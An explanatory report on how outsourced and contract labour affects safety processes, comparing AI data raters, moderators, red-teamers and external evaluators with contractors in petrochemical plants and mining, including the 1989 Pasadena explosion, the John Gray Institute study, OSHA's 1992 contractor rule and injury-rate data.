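# Contract and outsourced workers in AI safety processes

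## What AI companies outsource and why it bears on safety

AI companies outsource much of their safety work. Workers at other firms grade the answers used to train models, remove harmful posts, look for ways to make chatbots produce harmful or unwanted output before the public does, and test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Refineries, chemical plants and mines similarly outsource hazardous work. Since a 1989 explosion at a petrochemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, researchers have studied how such outsourcing affects safety.

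Most of the vocabulary comes from that research. The *host* is the company that owns the plant or AI model and buys work from outside. A *contractor* is the firm or self-employed person hired to do the work, and a *contract worker* is the individual who carries it out. Contractors often hire other contractors, and two or more layers between the host and the person doing the work make a *subcontracting chain*.

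A *safety process* is any routine meant to find, prevent or contain harm. Examples include the permit a refinery welder needs before lighting a torch and the tests a developer runs on a model before release. *Process safety* has a narrower meaning: the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions, rather than everyday injuries such as cuts, falls and strained backs. A plant can have very few everyday injuries and still be close to disaster, because a corroding pipe hurts nobody until it bursts. *Safety culture* means the shared habits and expectations that decide whether people follow safeguards and speak up. One sign of it is how people treat a newcomer who stops a job over a concern that turns out to be unfounded.

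### The kinds of outsourced work

AI models learn how to behave from examples that people have labeled or rated. Labelers tag data, for example by marking a passage as hate speech, and raters grade a model's answers or pick the better of two. Anthropic states in the system card for its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models (the safety report published with them) that workers from outside data platforms do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Mistakes in labeling or rating end up in the model. If raters approve confident but wrong answers about drug doses, training makes such answers more common. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024), doctoral student Zach Robertson describes annotation as the place "where we add in our values as a society".

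Content moderators decide which posts, images and videos stay on a platform. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, points out that developers train language models partly on social media text that moderators have already sorted. A post that a moderator wrongly passes may therefore reach users and later be used to train a model. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) found Brazilians checking 40 posts and ads an hour for Meta through the vendor Appen. The workers often turned to ChatGPT for help, so some of the judgments Meta was paying people to make came from another company's chatbot.

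Red-teamers try to make a model produce bomb recipes or reveal private data, and they record what works. The developer then retrains the model or adjusts the filters around it. OpenAI (2025) describes a network of individual experts, research institutions and civil society groups that looks for cybersecurity, biological, chemical and societal risks. Other red-teamers are ordinary crowd workers. If none of them thinks to try an attack that would work, the developer does not know that the safeguards fail to stop it.

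Capability testing measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as plan a laboratory procedure or break into a network. Third-party evaluators, including the research organizations METR and Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular, run some of these tests before release. Anthropic ran most evaluations of Mythos 5 itself, but outside evaluators' findings contributed to its launch decision. If an evaluator underestimates a model's dangerous capabilities, the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. The testing itself can also cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that in 2026 a misconfigured environment at Irregular gave models being tested access to the public internet.

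Contractors also handle operations and support. They run the platforms raters use, store the instruction manuals and read samples of real conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta said they saw users' private information; Meta replied that it limits what they see. The safety processes here are security and access control, and a lapse can expose a model's known faults to anyone looking for them. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI, a large data vendor, left client files open to anyone with the link, including at least seven confidential Google manuals on problems with its Bard chatbot.

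At least one AI company has overlooked the platforms its contractors use when assessing risk. Anthropic later wrote that an earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed that February from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

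### One rating task, from guideline to training

Google uses contract raters for tasks such as checking the facts in its AI models' answers. In 2025, about 1,400 raters worked under Google's contract with GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, according to The Nation (2025). AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that GlobalLogic employed some of them directly and others through at least seven staffing firms. A rater at Digitive, one of those firms, therefore worked on a Google product under a GlobalLogic contract but was paid by Digitive.

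Google sets the policy for rating, and vendors may add their own rules. Surge AI's contract workers help train models such as Claude through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech. Futurism reports that Surge AI had safety guidelines covering medical advice, hate speech and violence. Vendors usually train the raters, many of whom call the training inadequate. Raters then receive tasks on a platform with a timer; one Digitive worker had five minutes for each.

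Quality checks focus mostly on the workers. Telus, another of Google's vendors, scores raters every week on quality-control tasks, according to one rater, and automated systems at many vendors suspend people who miss their targets. Such checks can catch a careless rater, but they are much less likely to catch a bad instruction, because the vendor grades raters on how well they follow it.

A rater can stop work on a single task by skipping or escalating it, though Google encourages this less than it did. It used to urge raters to skip specialized answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began telling them to rate the parts they understood. The vendor can suspend the rater, and Google can end the vendor's contract. A rater who thinks the guideline itself is wrong has to get that message through Digitive and GlobalLogic to Google, which is harder because management is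 divided. In interviews summarized by OnLabor, a labor law blog, contract workers said that the technology company runs the tasks while the contractor handles pay, benefits and protections, so the manager who understands the problem is not the worker's employer.

Kenyan labelers on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, according to Brookings. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), an investigation by the Dutch nonprofit SOMO, identified at least 30 intermediaries between AI data workers and five companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

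The finished rating goes back to the developer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, the developer collects many comparisons between pairs of answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters will prefer. It then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Random rating errors matter much less in this scheme than errors that raters share. Suppose 80 percent of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and raters press the wrong button at random one time in ten. A still wins 74 percent of the comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). In general, if a share *p* prefers A and the random error rate is *e*, the observed share is (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*). If *p* is above one half and *e* is below one half, the observed share also stays above one half, so random errors weaken the majority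 preference without reversing it. Shared errors do not cancel out, and collecting more ratings only reinforces them. A faulty guideline can produce shared errors, and so can haste, if raters who are short of time tend to approve whatever reads fluently.

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that Reuters obtained, set out which chatbot behaviors staff and contractors should accept when building and training its products. These included "sensual" chats with children, as the programmer Willison (2025) noted. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed some of the worst passages, according to TechRadar's *Meta’s AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety*. Because the error was in Meta's own rules, contract workers who followed them perfectly would have passed it into training, and they could have helped prevent this only by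 objecting.

### Three explanations from research on insecure work

The broader evidence on precarious employment (temporary, insecure or subcontracted work) gives some reason to expect problems in such chains. *The global expansion of precarious employment*, by Quinlan, Mayhew and Bohle, reviewed 93 publications and found that 76 linked this kind of work to worse health and safety, measured by injuries, disease or exposure to hazards, among other things. A count of studies doesn't measure the size of the effect, and the review mixed many kinds of insecure job. In 2004, Quinlan and Bohle sorted the likely causes into three groups: economic and reward pressures, disorganization, and regulatory failure. Underhill and Quinlan (2011), in *How Precarious Employment Affects Health and Safety at Work*, applied this model to temporary agency workers in the Australian state of Victoria, using injured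 workers' compensation files and five focus groups.

Under *economic pressure*, easily replaced workers work faster, accept dangerous jobs and keep quiet about minor injuries because they fear losing income. One agency worker in a warehouse told the researchers that "the clock is on the agency people even more" than on permanent staff, and that colleagues had passed out in the heat because they expected to lose hours if they slowed down. Something similar can happen in AI testing. A former worker for the platform Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having two hours to make a model break its rules, with no pay if the attempt failed. Those terms encourage testers to find an easy failure quickly, since they risk going unpaid if they spend the time looking for a subtle one.

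Quinlan and Bohle use *disorganization* to mean what happens when a workplace lacks a stable workforce. Newcomers get little introduction, procedures lapse, and nobody is sure who is responsible for what. Another warehouse worker compared raising a safety concern to a game of ping-pong, in which the agency blamed the host and the host said it wasn't involved. Underhill and Quinlan found that some hosts learned of an agency worker's injury only when the compensation claim came in, and so had little on record to help them prevent the next one.

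*Regulatory failure* covers both gaps in legal protection and rules that nobody enforces. Australian law, for example, long treated food delivery riders as self-employed, so a rider injured on the job had no claim to workers' compensation, and no tribunal set a minimum rate that might have let riders afford to slow down. *The Struggle to Regulate Precarious Work Arrangements* (Underhill and Quinlan, 2024) describes the campaign that led parliament to provide for minimum standards in February 2024. Data workers face similar gaps in protection. About a fifth of those in the American survey were independent contractors, with no right to the minimum wage or workers' compensation. In parts of Asia and Africa, many have no written terms at all, according to the German development agency GIZ (2026).

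Quinlan and Bohle built their model to explain harm to workers, but if a rater's haste harms anyone, it harms users. The model also lists risk factors without predicting which outcome each one leads to, so applying it to AI is an analogy that needs its own evidence.

A coal mine explosion is a partly comparable case, because the hazard was one of process safety. In May 2020 a methane explosion at the Grosvenor mine in Queensland severely burned five workers. All five, like the rest of the mining workforce there, were labor hire, meaning that an agency employed them and the mine could remove them without giving a reason. The official inquiry found these workers reluctant to raise safety concerns for fear of losing their jobs, and Underhill and Quinlan add that the arrangement blurred responsibility for managing safety. The company later hired its miners directly. This does not prove that silence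 caused the explosion, but mines rely partly on workers to detect gas, and workers who are afraid to speak are less likely to report it.

### The claim and the case against it

This report tests the claim that outsourcing weakens safety processes. The argument is that when a host company splits work among several employers, it hears about fewer problems, workers know less about the hazards, and no one is sure who is responsible for a given safeguard.

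The counterargument is that outsiders bring things an AI company lacks, such as expertise. For one of its biological tests, Anthropic worked with the company Dyno Therapeutics and compared Mythos 5 with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Few AI developers could assemble such a group from their own staff. Vendors also make it easier to work at scale, because they can find raters in many languages and let them go when a project ends, although this flexibility makes the raters' jobs insecure.

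Independence is the most interesting of the supposed benefits because it makes the contractor's distance from the host an advantage. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessors guard against a company simply confirming its own beliefs, and gives the example of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained a version for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Outside reviewers examined the method, and OpenAI changed it in response to their comments. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is specific, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it did not adopt the others.

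The assessors' independence has limits. They sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, though their payment never depends on the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessments complement internal safety work but cannot replace it.

Both positions could be right about different people. Robertson, the Stanford student, earned $100 an hour writing hard reasoning questions for OpenAI, and had read that other contract workers received $1 or $2. An evaluator with a scientific reputation and other clients can risk reporting bad news. A rater whom an automated system can suspend without explanation is in a much weaker position, and economic pressure and disorganization should most affect the work of people in that position. Outsourcing doesn't cause every fault in outsourced work, since a developer's own employees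 would also make mistakes with five minutes per task and a poor guideline. The fair comparison is between contract workers and direct employees who do the same job under the same conditions.

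## Petrochemical plants after the 1989 Pasadena explosion

The Pasadena explosion killed 23 people at a plastics plant in October 1989, during maintenance that the plant had contracted out. The US government then paid for a national comparison of contract workers and direct employees in the petrochemical industry, and in 1992 it issued a federal rule setting out the duties of plant operators and contractors to each other. The official account of the accident is *Implications for Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry* (1990), a report to the president by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety.

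### The maintenance job and the open valve

The plant was the Phillips 66 Company's Houston Chemical Complex, which made the polyethylene used in milk bottles. It had 905 employees and about 600 contract workers, who mostly did maintenance and construction. Phillips made the plastic by reacting ethylene gas, dissolved in isobutane, in long loops of pressurized pipe. Plastic particles sank into vertical pipes called settling legs and came out through a valve at the bottom.

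The legs often clogged. To clear one, workers shut a ball valve at the top of the leg, took the leg apart and pulled out the blockage while the reactor kept running. During the job, only that valve held back the flammable gas in the reactor.

Phillips operators isolated each clogged leg by closing its valve, locking it and disconnecting the air hoses that turned it. A crew from Fish Engineering and Construction, the regular maintenance contractor, then removed the plastic. The crew started on three clogged legs on Sunday, October 22. Witnesses told OSHA that a Phillips operator had prepared all three correctly. The crew cleared the first leg without trouble. On Monday morning they opened another and removed part of the plug, but the rest stayed stuck 12 to 18 inches below the valve. After lunch a Fish worker went to the control room to ask a Phillips operator for help. Shortly afterwards,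 gas burst out of the open leg.

The reactor lost about 99 percent of its contents, more than 85,000 pounds of gas, within seconds. Within two minutes the gas cloud ignited and exploded with the force of 2.4 tons of TNT. Rescuers found 22 bodies at the plant, all within 250 feet of the leak, and another victim died in a hospital.

Accounts differ on how many people were injured. OSHA's report gives "more than 130", while Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged* (1991) gives 232. Bethea, in *Explosion and Fire at the Phillips Company Houston Chemical Complex, Pasadena, TX*, counts 314, of whom 185 worked for Phillips and 129 for contractors. The later totals may include lighter injuries. Bethea reports two contract workers among the dead, while the Oil & Gas Journal article reports four.

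Investigators found the valve open. Someone had reconnected its air hoses the wrong way round, so the valve would open even with its switch set to "closed". Bond (1991) points out in *Explosion at the Phillips' Houston chemical complex, Pasadena, 23 October 1989* that the mistake was easy to make because the connectors for opening and closing were identical. The lock was not in place, and it could have locked the valve open as easily as shut.

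OSHA also faulted how Phillips had designed the job. The company's corporate rules, like normal industry practice, called for a second barrier whenever anyone opened a pipe that carried hydrocarbons, either another valve or a blind flange (a solid plate bolted across the pipe). The Pasadena plant's own procedure for settling legs left out the second barrier.

Nobody established who reconnected the hoses. Phillips's investigators, whom Bethea quotes, could not interview the surviving Fish workers about the accident. One of those workers had earlier said that a Phillips operator was at the leg, but a Phillips employee's statement and the position of the operator's body seemed to contradict this. The accident therefore doesn't prove that contract workers make more mistakes, but it does show the danger of a handover in which one company's workers rely on another's to have made a valve safe. OSHA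 found that Phillips had not enforced an effective permit system for either group.

OSHA proposed fining Phillips $5.66 million for willful violations, after finding that the company had largely ignored warnings from its own safety staff and outside consultants. It proposed fining Fish $724,000 for bringing vehicles into the unit and doing hot work, such as welding, without permits. Phillips paid $4 million in a settlement that dropped the word "willful", and Fish paid $100,000.

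In its defense, Phillips said workers at the complex had reported no injuries causing lost workdays in 1987 and 1988, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Phillips Homes In on Pasadena Blast Cause* (1990). This does not conflict with any of OSHA's findings, because lost workdays measure everyday injuries rather than process safety.

### What the John Gray Institute measured

Fish had been involved in another fatal accident at the same complex three months before the explosion. At a congressional hearing in November 1989, union representatives argued that the two accidents were part of a wider problem of poorly trained contract workers, according to SAFTENG's *The infamous “Process Safety Contractor Safety Study” by the John Gray Institute*. OSHA had little data to answer them. It commissioned a study from the John Gray Institute with a $1.3 million grant. The institute, part of the Lamar University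 system in Beaumont, Texas, had links to both management and labor. A steering committee from petrochemical companies, contractors, unions, universities and the safety professions guided the work.

The researchers collected four sets of data: a national survey of plant managers, case studies of nine plants, a survey of 600 direct employees and 600 contract workers, and a survey of 300 contracting firms. The managers' replies came from 256 companies in five branches of the industry. The nine plants, which were not a random sample, were three plastics plants, three organic chemical plants, two refineries and a synthetic rubber plant. Two belonged to corporations with a reputation for model safety programs, and the steering committee had labeled four "problematic".

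Contract workers worked 32 percent of the hours in normal periods and 54 percent during turnarounds, when a plant shuts a unit down to overhaul it. They were also newer to the work. About 45 percent had five years or less in the industry, compared with 16 percent of direct employees, and 18 percent had been with their employer for less than a year, compared with 4 percent of direct employees.

All the data sources showed that contract workers received less safety training than direct employees, both before starting work and each year afterwards. The training they did get also did less to reduce their chance of injury. In the case studies, contract workers knew less about the plant's hazards and what to do in an emergency.

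Supervision of contractors was also looser. Managers most often monitored a contractor's safety by requiring accident reports, which reveal a problem only after someone is hurt. Seven of the nine plants either did not track their contractors' safety performance or seemed to give it little attention, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Contradictions Seen in OSHA's Safety Study* (1990). A quarter of the managers surveyed did not know how many contract workers had died at their plants, compared with only 1.4 percent who did not know the number for their own employees.

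The worker survey asked people about their injuries in 1989.

| Injury reported for 1989 | Direct employees | Contract workers |
|---|---|---|
| Needed first aid on the job | 16% | 20% |
| Needed a doctor | 9% | 15% |
| Led to lost time or light duty | 7% | 10% |

If these were simple random samples of 600 people per group, the gap in injuries needing a doctor is unlikely to be due to chance, while the other two gaps are borderline. The bigger problem is that the two groups did different jobs. Contract workers did much of the renovation, turnaround and maintenance work, which is more dangerous whoever does it, so these raw percentages can't be used to separate the effect of the job from the effect of the employer.

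Evidence from one of the nine plants suggests that the employer, or at least the host company, affects safety. The plant's managers took charge of everyone on site and gave contract workers much the same training, testing and oversight as employees. Contractors had to meet strict safety requirements before bidding, and they paid wages comparable to the plant's own. Nearly 90 percent of the contract workers had been there since the plant was built, and several had left a departing contractor to stay at the plant. This plant had the best combined safety record of the nine, according to OSHA's summary of the early findings. But it differed from the others in pay, turnover and management, so it is impossible to tell from this one case which of these made it safer.

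Elsewhere, contract workers and direct employees often worked apart. Relations between them were openly hostile at all but one of the unionized plants in the study. The researchers also found that keeping contract workers separate, partly for safety reasons, caused communication failures that led people to bypass safety procedures.

### The dispute over the findings

The preliminary results, published in 1990, were inconsistent. The managers' survey suggested that plants were using more contractors because the industry was expanding, but managers in the case studies mainly cited cost, chiefly lower wages, no benefits and the freedom to pay for labor only when they needed it. The survey also showed deaths per million hours worked falling at the same rate for contract workers and direct employees as total hours rose, while the case studies found higher injury rates among contract workers at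 every plant that had the data.

Some of this conflict probably comes from the managers' ignorance. A quarter of the survey's respondents couldn't say how many contract workers had died, so the survey is a weak basis for comparing death rates. The survey also found that contract workers' injury rates fell as they worked more hours, which is easier to reconcile with the case studies. We would expect this if familiarity with a plant protects people. Keeping the same workers for years, the main aim of the managers at the model plant, would build that familiarity.

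Industry attacked the final report when it appeared in 1991, as recorded in Oil & Gas Journal's *Petrochem Health, Safety Training at Issue* (1991). The Chemical Manufacturers Association said the study had not shown "any link between the use of contractors and major process accidents" and had recommended remedies for problems it had not demonstrated. The association also denied that contract work had grown significantly, that direct employment had shrunk, or that everyone on a site needs the same training regardless of the job. The president of Exxon Chemical said the company's incident data showed no connection between contractors and the causes of incidents. Brown & Root, a large contractor, complained that the report treated all contractors as incapable of training their workers.

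The association was right about process accidents, because the study measured everyday injuries. But the researchers had reported that plants did not adequately record near misses, or fires and explosions that hurt nobody. Without adequate records, the study could not have found a link to major accidents even if one existed.

The study's figures contradict the association's position on employment, because direct jobs in the industries covered by the case studies fell from 165,200 in 1979 to 118,100 in 1989. The objection to uniform training is reasonable, since a painter and a pipefitter face different hazards, and the report accepted that different risks call for different training. But the objection does not explain why contract workers in the more dangerous jobs received less training.

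Robert Wages, president of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union, criticized the report from the other side. He said that companies had obstructed the research and that contracting was far more common than the report indicated. He thought the report should have said outright that contract work is inherently less safe. However, contract workers at the model plant had low injury rates, which is evidence against that claim.

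### Why a host might choose the less safe arrangement

Liability law may discourage plants from training contract workers themselves, even if training by the host works better. In *Job Safety and Contract Workers in the Petrochemical Industry* (1995), which used the John Gray data, the economist James Rebitzer argued that American law penalizes a host for directing contract workers, and that hosts respond by limiting their involvement with them.

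An injured employee normally receives workers' compensation without having to prove fault, and in return cannot sue the employer. A contract worker's employer is the contractor, so the worker can often collect compensation through the contractor and then sue the plant. The plant can argue that an independent contractor controlled the work, but this defense is weaker if the plant trained and supervised the people doing it. Managers also worry about "co-employment", meaning that a court might treat the plant as a second employer with an employer's obligations.

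Court decisions support this part of the argument but suggest that the penalty has limits. In a review of Texas cases, Occupational Health & Safety (2005) explains that a host that keeps some control over a contractor's work is liable if it doesn't exercise that control with reasonable care. But in a case involving the chemical company Hoechst Celanese, the court described a "narrow duty of care", which requires that the host's safety rules not unreasonably increase the danger. A plant with sensible rules should be able to meet that standard. Fear of liability may therefore have kept hosts further from contractors' work than the law required, at least in Texas.

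Rebitzer next argues that hosts leave training and supervision to contractors, and there is good evidence that they do. In the John Gray survey, 76 percent of contractors said that they were mainly responsible for safety training on site. The evidence that hosts do this to avoid co-employment is weaker, but there is some. The model plant took charge of contract workers against its parent corporation's policy of avoiding co-employment. H2Tools, a hydrogen safety resource, describes a facility that sought to avoid co-employment by barring contract workers from production meetings, training and safety meetings, although they did similar jobs to employees, in the same group, every day. Hosts could also stay out of training to save money, since a plant that trains another company's workers bears the cost and may soon lose them.

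The claim that the host's training works better rests on the survey of workers, in which Rebitzer found that training and supervision by the host went with fewer injuries than training and supervision by the contractor. The host knows what is in the pipes, which may explain the difference. But this is a correlation from a single survey, based on what workers remembered and chose to report, and plants that train contract workers themselves may also maintain their equipment better. The kind of work matters as well. CDC's *Nonstandard Work Arrangements* summarizes Rebitzer as finding that contract workers' injury rates were higher especially in maintenance and turnarounds, where the hazards are greatest.

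These steps imply that each company can act sensibly in its own interest and still produce more accidents than necessary. Paying the contractor to train people properly may not fix this, because a contractor can't teach hazards that the host has never explained to it. Injuries raise a contractor's insurance premiums, which should also encourage it to train its workers. But Rebitzer noted that some petrochemical hosts traditionally paid their contractors' workers' compensation costs as part of the contract, which gave those contractors less to gain from preventing injuries.

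Later evidence from South Korea supports the premise that liability affects how companies use contract workers. *Outsourcing Workplace Safety* (Ha, 2021) studied a 2017 change in the law that made companies accountable for the safety of contract workers as well as their own employees. The number of contract workers fell by 18.1 percent in affected workplaces relative to unaffected ones. The companies did not hire enough people directly to replace them, and their existing employees worked longer hours. The result also suggests a drawback of extending liability, since some contract workers lost their jobs and longer hours can be hazardous.

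Thomas Kochan of MIT, a co-author of the John Gray report, treated the same findings as a management problem, first in *Managing the safety of contingent workers* (Kochan 1992) and then in a 1994 article with Rebitzer and two other colleagues, *Human Resource Strategies and Contingent Workers*. A plant's methods for choosing, training and consulting workers generally covered only its own employees, although contract workers beside them faced the same hazards. Kochan and his colleagues therefore saw the growth of contract work as a challenge to both company personnel policy and labor law built around a single employer. The 1994 article agrees with Rebitzer's, but the two used the same data and shared an author, so they count as one piece of evidence.

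### The contractor duties in the 1992 rule

OSHA had begun work on a process safety rule before the explosion and sped it up afterwards. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) came out in February of that year and took effect in May. Paragraph (h) of the rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers contractors who do maintenance, repair, turnarounds, major renovation or specialty work on or next to a process that uses dangerous quantities of hazardous chemicals. It excludes services such as cleaning, catering and deliveries if they do not affect process safety.

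The host has six duties:

1. When choosing a contractor, it must obtain and evaluate information about the contractor's safety record and programs. In the John Gray study, 38 percent of employees worked at plants with no formal procedure for this. The rule sets no minimum score, so a host may look at a bad record and hire the contractor anyway.
2. It must tell the contractor about known fire, explosion and toxic release hazards connected with the work.
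3. It must explain the relevant parts of the plant's emergency plan.
4. It must have safe work practices that control when contract workers enter and leave process areas and what happens while they are there. A related paragraph applies the plant's practices for locking out equipment and opening pipes to contract workers as well as employees.
5. It must periodically evaluate whether the contractor is meeting its own duties under the rule.
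6. It must keep a log of contract workers' injuries and illnesses related to their work in process areas.

The contractor has five:

1. It must make sure that each worker is trained to do the job safely.
2. It must make sure that each worker has been told about the relevant hazards and the emergency plan.
3. It must document the training, recording who took it, when, and how the contractor checked that the worker had understood.
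4. It must make sure that its workers follow the plant's safety rules.
5. It must warn the host about any special hazards its work creates and any hazards it finds.

The host thus informs the contractor about hazards, and the contractor informs its workers. If the contractor passes on only part of what it was told, the host may not find out until its next periodic evaluation. Phillips had accepted a stricter arrangement in its 1991 settlement with OSHA. Under the terms Bethea quotes, Phillips itself would "ensure that contract employees are trained in necessary work practices and emergency procedures".

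The contractor's last duty is to report information back from the people doing the work to the company that owns the hazardous plant. When an incident involves a contractor's work, the rule also requires the investigating team to include a contract worker. At Pasadena, Phillips's investigators had been unable to question any of the Fish workers.

Better communication alone probably would not have prevented the Pasadena explosion. Phillips said its staff knew the isolation procedure and the consequences of ignoring it. A second barrier would have held back the gas even if someone had opened the valve by mistake. Other parts of the rule address the lack of a second barrier more directly, including the requirement that hosts systematically analyze what could go wrong in each process.

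OSHA's rule left out several of the study's main recommendations. The study recommended that plant management take responsibility for the safety of everyone on site. The rule gave hosts more duties but left training to the contractor, a division of labor that Rebitzer later criticized. The study also recommended common training standards for all petrochemical workers, but the rule lets each contractor decide what training a job needs.

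They had also recommended joint safety committees of managers and workers, with seats for contract workers. Frazier (1991) supported the idea on behalf of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, in *Managing Workplace Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry*. More than 80 percent of the plants already had such committees, but contract workers rarely took part. The rule requires hosts to consult employees and their representatives on process safety, but it does not require a committee.

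The study asked OSHA to make plants record injuries to everyone on site, and in October 1991 the head of OSHA promised to propose a rule on plant-wide records before the end of the year. The log of contract workers' injuries in process areas covers part of this recommendation, so Spewing Forth (2005), a workplace safety blog, goes slightly too far in saying that OSHA never acted on it. But the log stays with the plant, and official statistics went on counting those injuries under the contractor's industry.

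The rule did not end accidents when contractors open pipes. In 2024, workers from the contractor Repcon were doing maintenance at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, near Pasadena. Chemical Processing's *Who's Responsible When a Contractor Gets Killed?* reports that they were meant to open a flange on one section of piping but opened one on a nearby section that still held pressurized hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas. Two contract workers died and 13 other people were injured.

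## Contractor injury rates in oil and gas, mining and temporary work

The John Gray survey could not separate the effect of contract work from that of more dangerous jobs. Later studies use official records of thousands or millions of injuries, and most find that contract or temporary workers have higher rates of at least some kinds of injury. The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure hours and what they adjust for.

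### How a company's injury rate can leave out its contractors

American employers usually express their safety record as an *incident rate*, the number of recordable injuries (roughly, those that need more than first aid) per 200,000 hours worked:

incident rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time workers put in about 200,000 hours a year, so a rate of 1.0 means about one injury a year for every 100 of them.

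Suppose a refinery's own employees have 10 injuries in 2,000,000 hours, a rate of 1.0 per 200,000 hours, and contract workers on the same site have 15 injuries in 1,000,000 hours, a rate of 3.0. The rate for the whole site is 1.67, but the refinery publishes only its employees' rate. If it had once employed everyone directly and then contracted out the most dangerous third of the work, its published rate would have fallen 40 percent, from 1.67 to 1.0, while the number of injuries stayed the same.

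Real refineries' injury figures have had the same gap. In June 2010 Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official, told a Senate subcommittee that contractors did much of the most dangerous work at many refineries, and that their injuries "do not show up in the refinery operators' injury rates", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA deputy assistant secretary testifies before Senate Subcommittee*. National statistics also classify deaths by the employer's industry. Eleven workers died in the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Injuries, illnesses, and fatal injuries in mining in 2010* (2013) counted nine of them under mining, which includes oil and gas, and the other two under the industries of the contractors that employed them.

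Temporary agency workers raise a different counting problem. The host supervises temporary workers directly, whereas a contractor supervises its own crew, according to Philips and Waitzman's *Contractor Safety Prequalification* (2013). A temporary worker's injury therefore belongs in the host's injury log, while the compensation claim goes to the agency. As a result, according to Al-Tarawneh, Wurzelbacher and Bertke's *Comparative analyses of workers' compensation claims of injury* (2020), the industry that includes temporary agencies did not make the top 25 service industries for injuries in a national analysis based on employers' logs, but came second in Ohio's compensation records. *A staffing perspective on barriers to and facilitators of temporary worker safety* reports that employers are often confused about which of them should record a temporary worker's injury, so some injuries may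 be missing from the logs altogether.

### Oil and gas injuries and the missing hours

American oil and gas companies rely on contractors to drill and service their wells. In *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* (2024), Parasram, Socias-Morales and Reichard counted the amputations, eye losses and hospital admissions that employers reported to OSHA between January 2015 and July 2022. Of 2,101 reports, 1,473 came from well-servicing contractors, 491 from drilling contractors and 137 from the operators that hire them.

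Contractors thus accounted for 93.5 percent of the reports. Parasram and colleagues conclude that contract workers had a disproportionate number of injuries, but the data can't establish this because they do not include hours worked. Contractors supply much of the industry's labor, so we would expect them to report many of its injuries. Their injury rate would be 3.6 times the operators' rate if they worked 80 percent of the hours, but lower than the operators' if they worked 95 percent. The data also leave out several states with large oil industries, including California and New Mexico, and employers fail to report many injuries despite a legal requirement to do so.

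The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP) collects data on hours worked. For 2023, it reported 0.87 deaths per 100 million hours among its members' contract workers and 0.68 among their own employees. Those rates and the total of 27 deaths imply that 21 contract workers and 6 employees died, so two more employee deaths would have made the employees' rate higher than the contract workers'.

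Less serious injuries are more common and suggest a similar, modest difference between contract workers and employees. Contract workers had 726 of the 946 lost-workday injuries that IOGP members reported for 2024, or 77 percent, according to JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* (2025). The 2023 figures imply that contract workers worked about 73 percent of the hours that year. If their share was similar in 2024, their injury rate was about a fifth higher than employees'. None of these figures adjusts for the kind of work, and companies submit their data to IOGP voluntarily.

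### More deaths but fewer reported injuries in mining

American mining allows a better comparison because the law requires both mine operators and many of their contractors to report accidents and hours. In *Factors Associated With Fatal Mining Injuries Among Contractors and Operators* (2013), Muzaffar, Cummings and colleagues analyzed reports on 157,410 miners from 1998 to 2007, 699 of whom died. The odds that a reported accident was fatal were 2.8 times as high for contract workers as for the operators' employees (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 3.4).

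This does not mean that contract workers were 2.8 times as likely to die. The figure compares deaths with other reported accidents, so it would also rise if contractors simply failed to report minor injuries. The counts and hours that Muzaffar and colleagues published give the following rates per 200,000 hours:

| Outcome | Contract workers | Operators' employees | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.036 | 0.023 | 1.6 |
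| Permanent disability | 0.048 | 0.057 | 0.8 |
| Days away from work only | 1.57 | 2.15 | 0.7 |
| Restricted duty only | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| No lost or restricted days | 1.08 | 1.63 | 0.7 |

Per hour worked, contract workers were 1.6 times as likely to die but had lower reported rates of every other outcome. Under-reporting would produce this pattern, since a company can leave a sprained wrist off the record much more easily than a death. The kind of work could also produce it, since truck drivers were the largest group among the contract workers who died, and driving a heavy truck may cause few injuries but a high share of fatal ones. The researchers did not adjust for task or job title, so their data do not show how much each explanation contributes.

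They give one reason to doubt that under-reporting explains everything. Contract workers' accidents were unusually likely to be fatal when they happened during the day shift to people who had already worked more than eight hours. Most of these people had started the night before. Tiredness explains this better than a general habit of hiding injuries.

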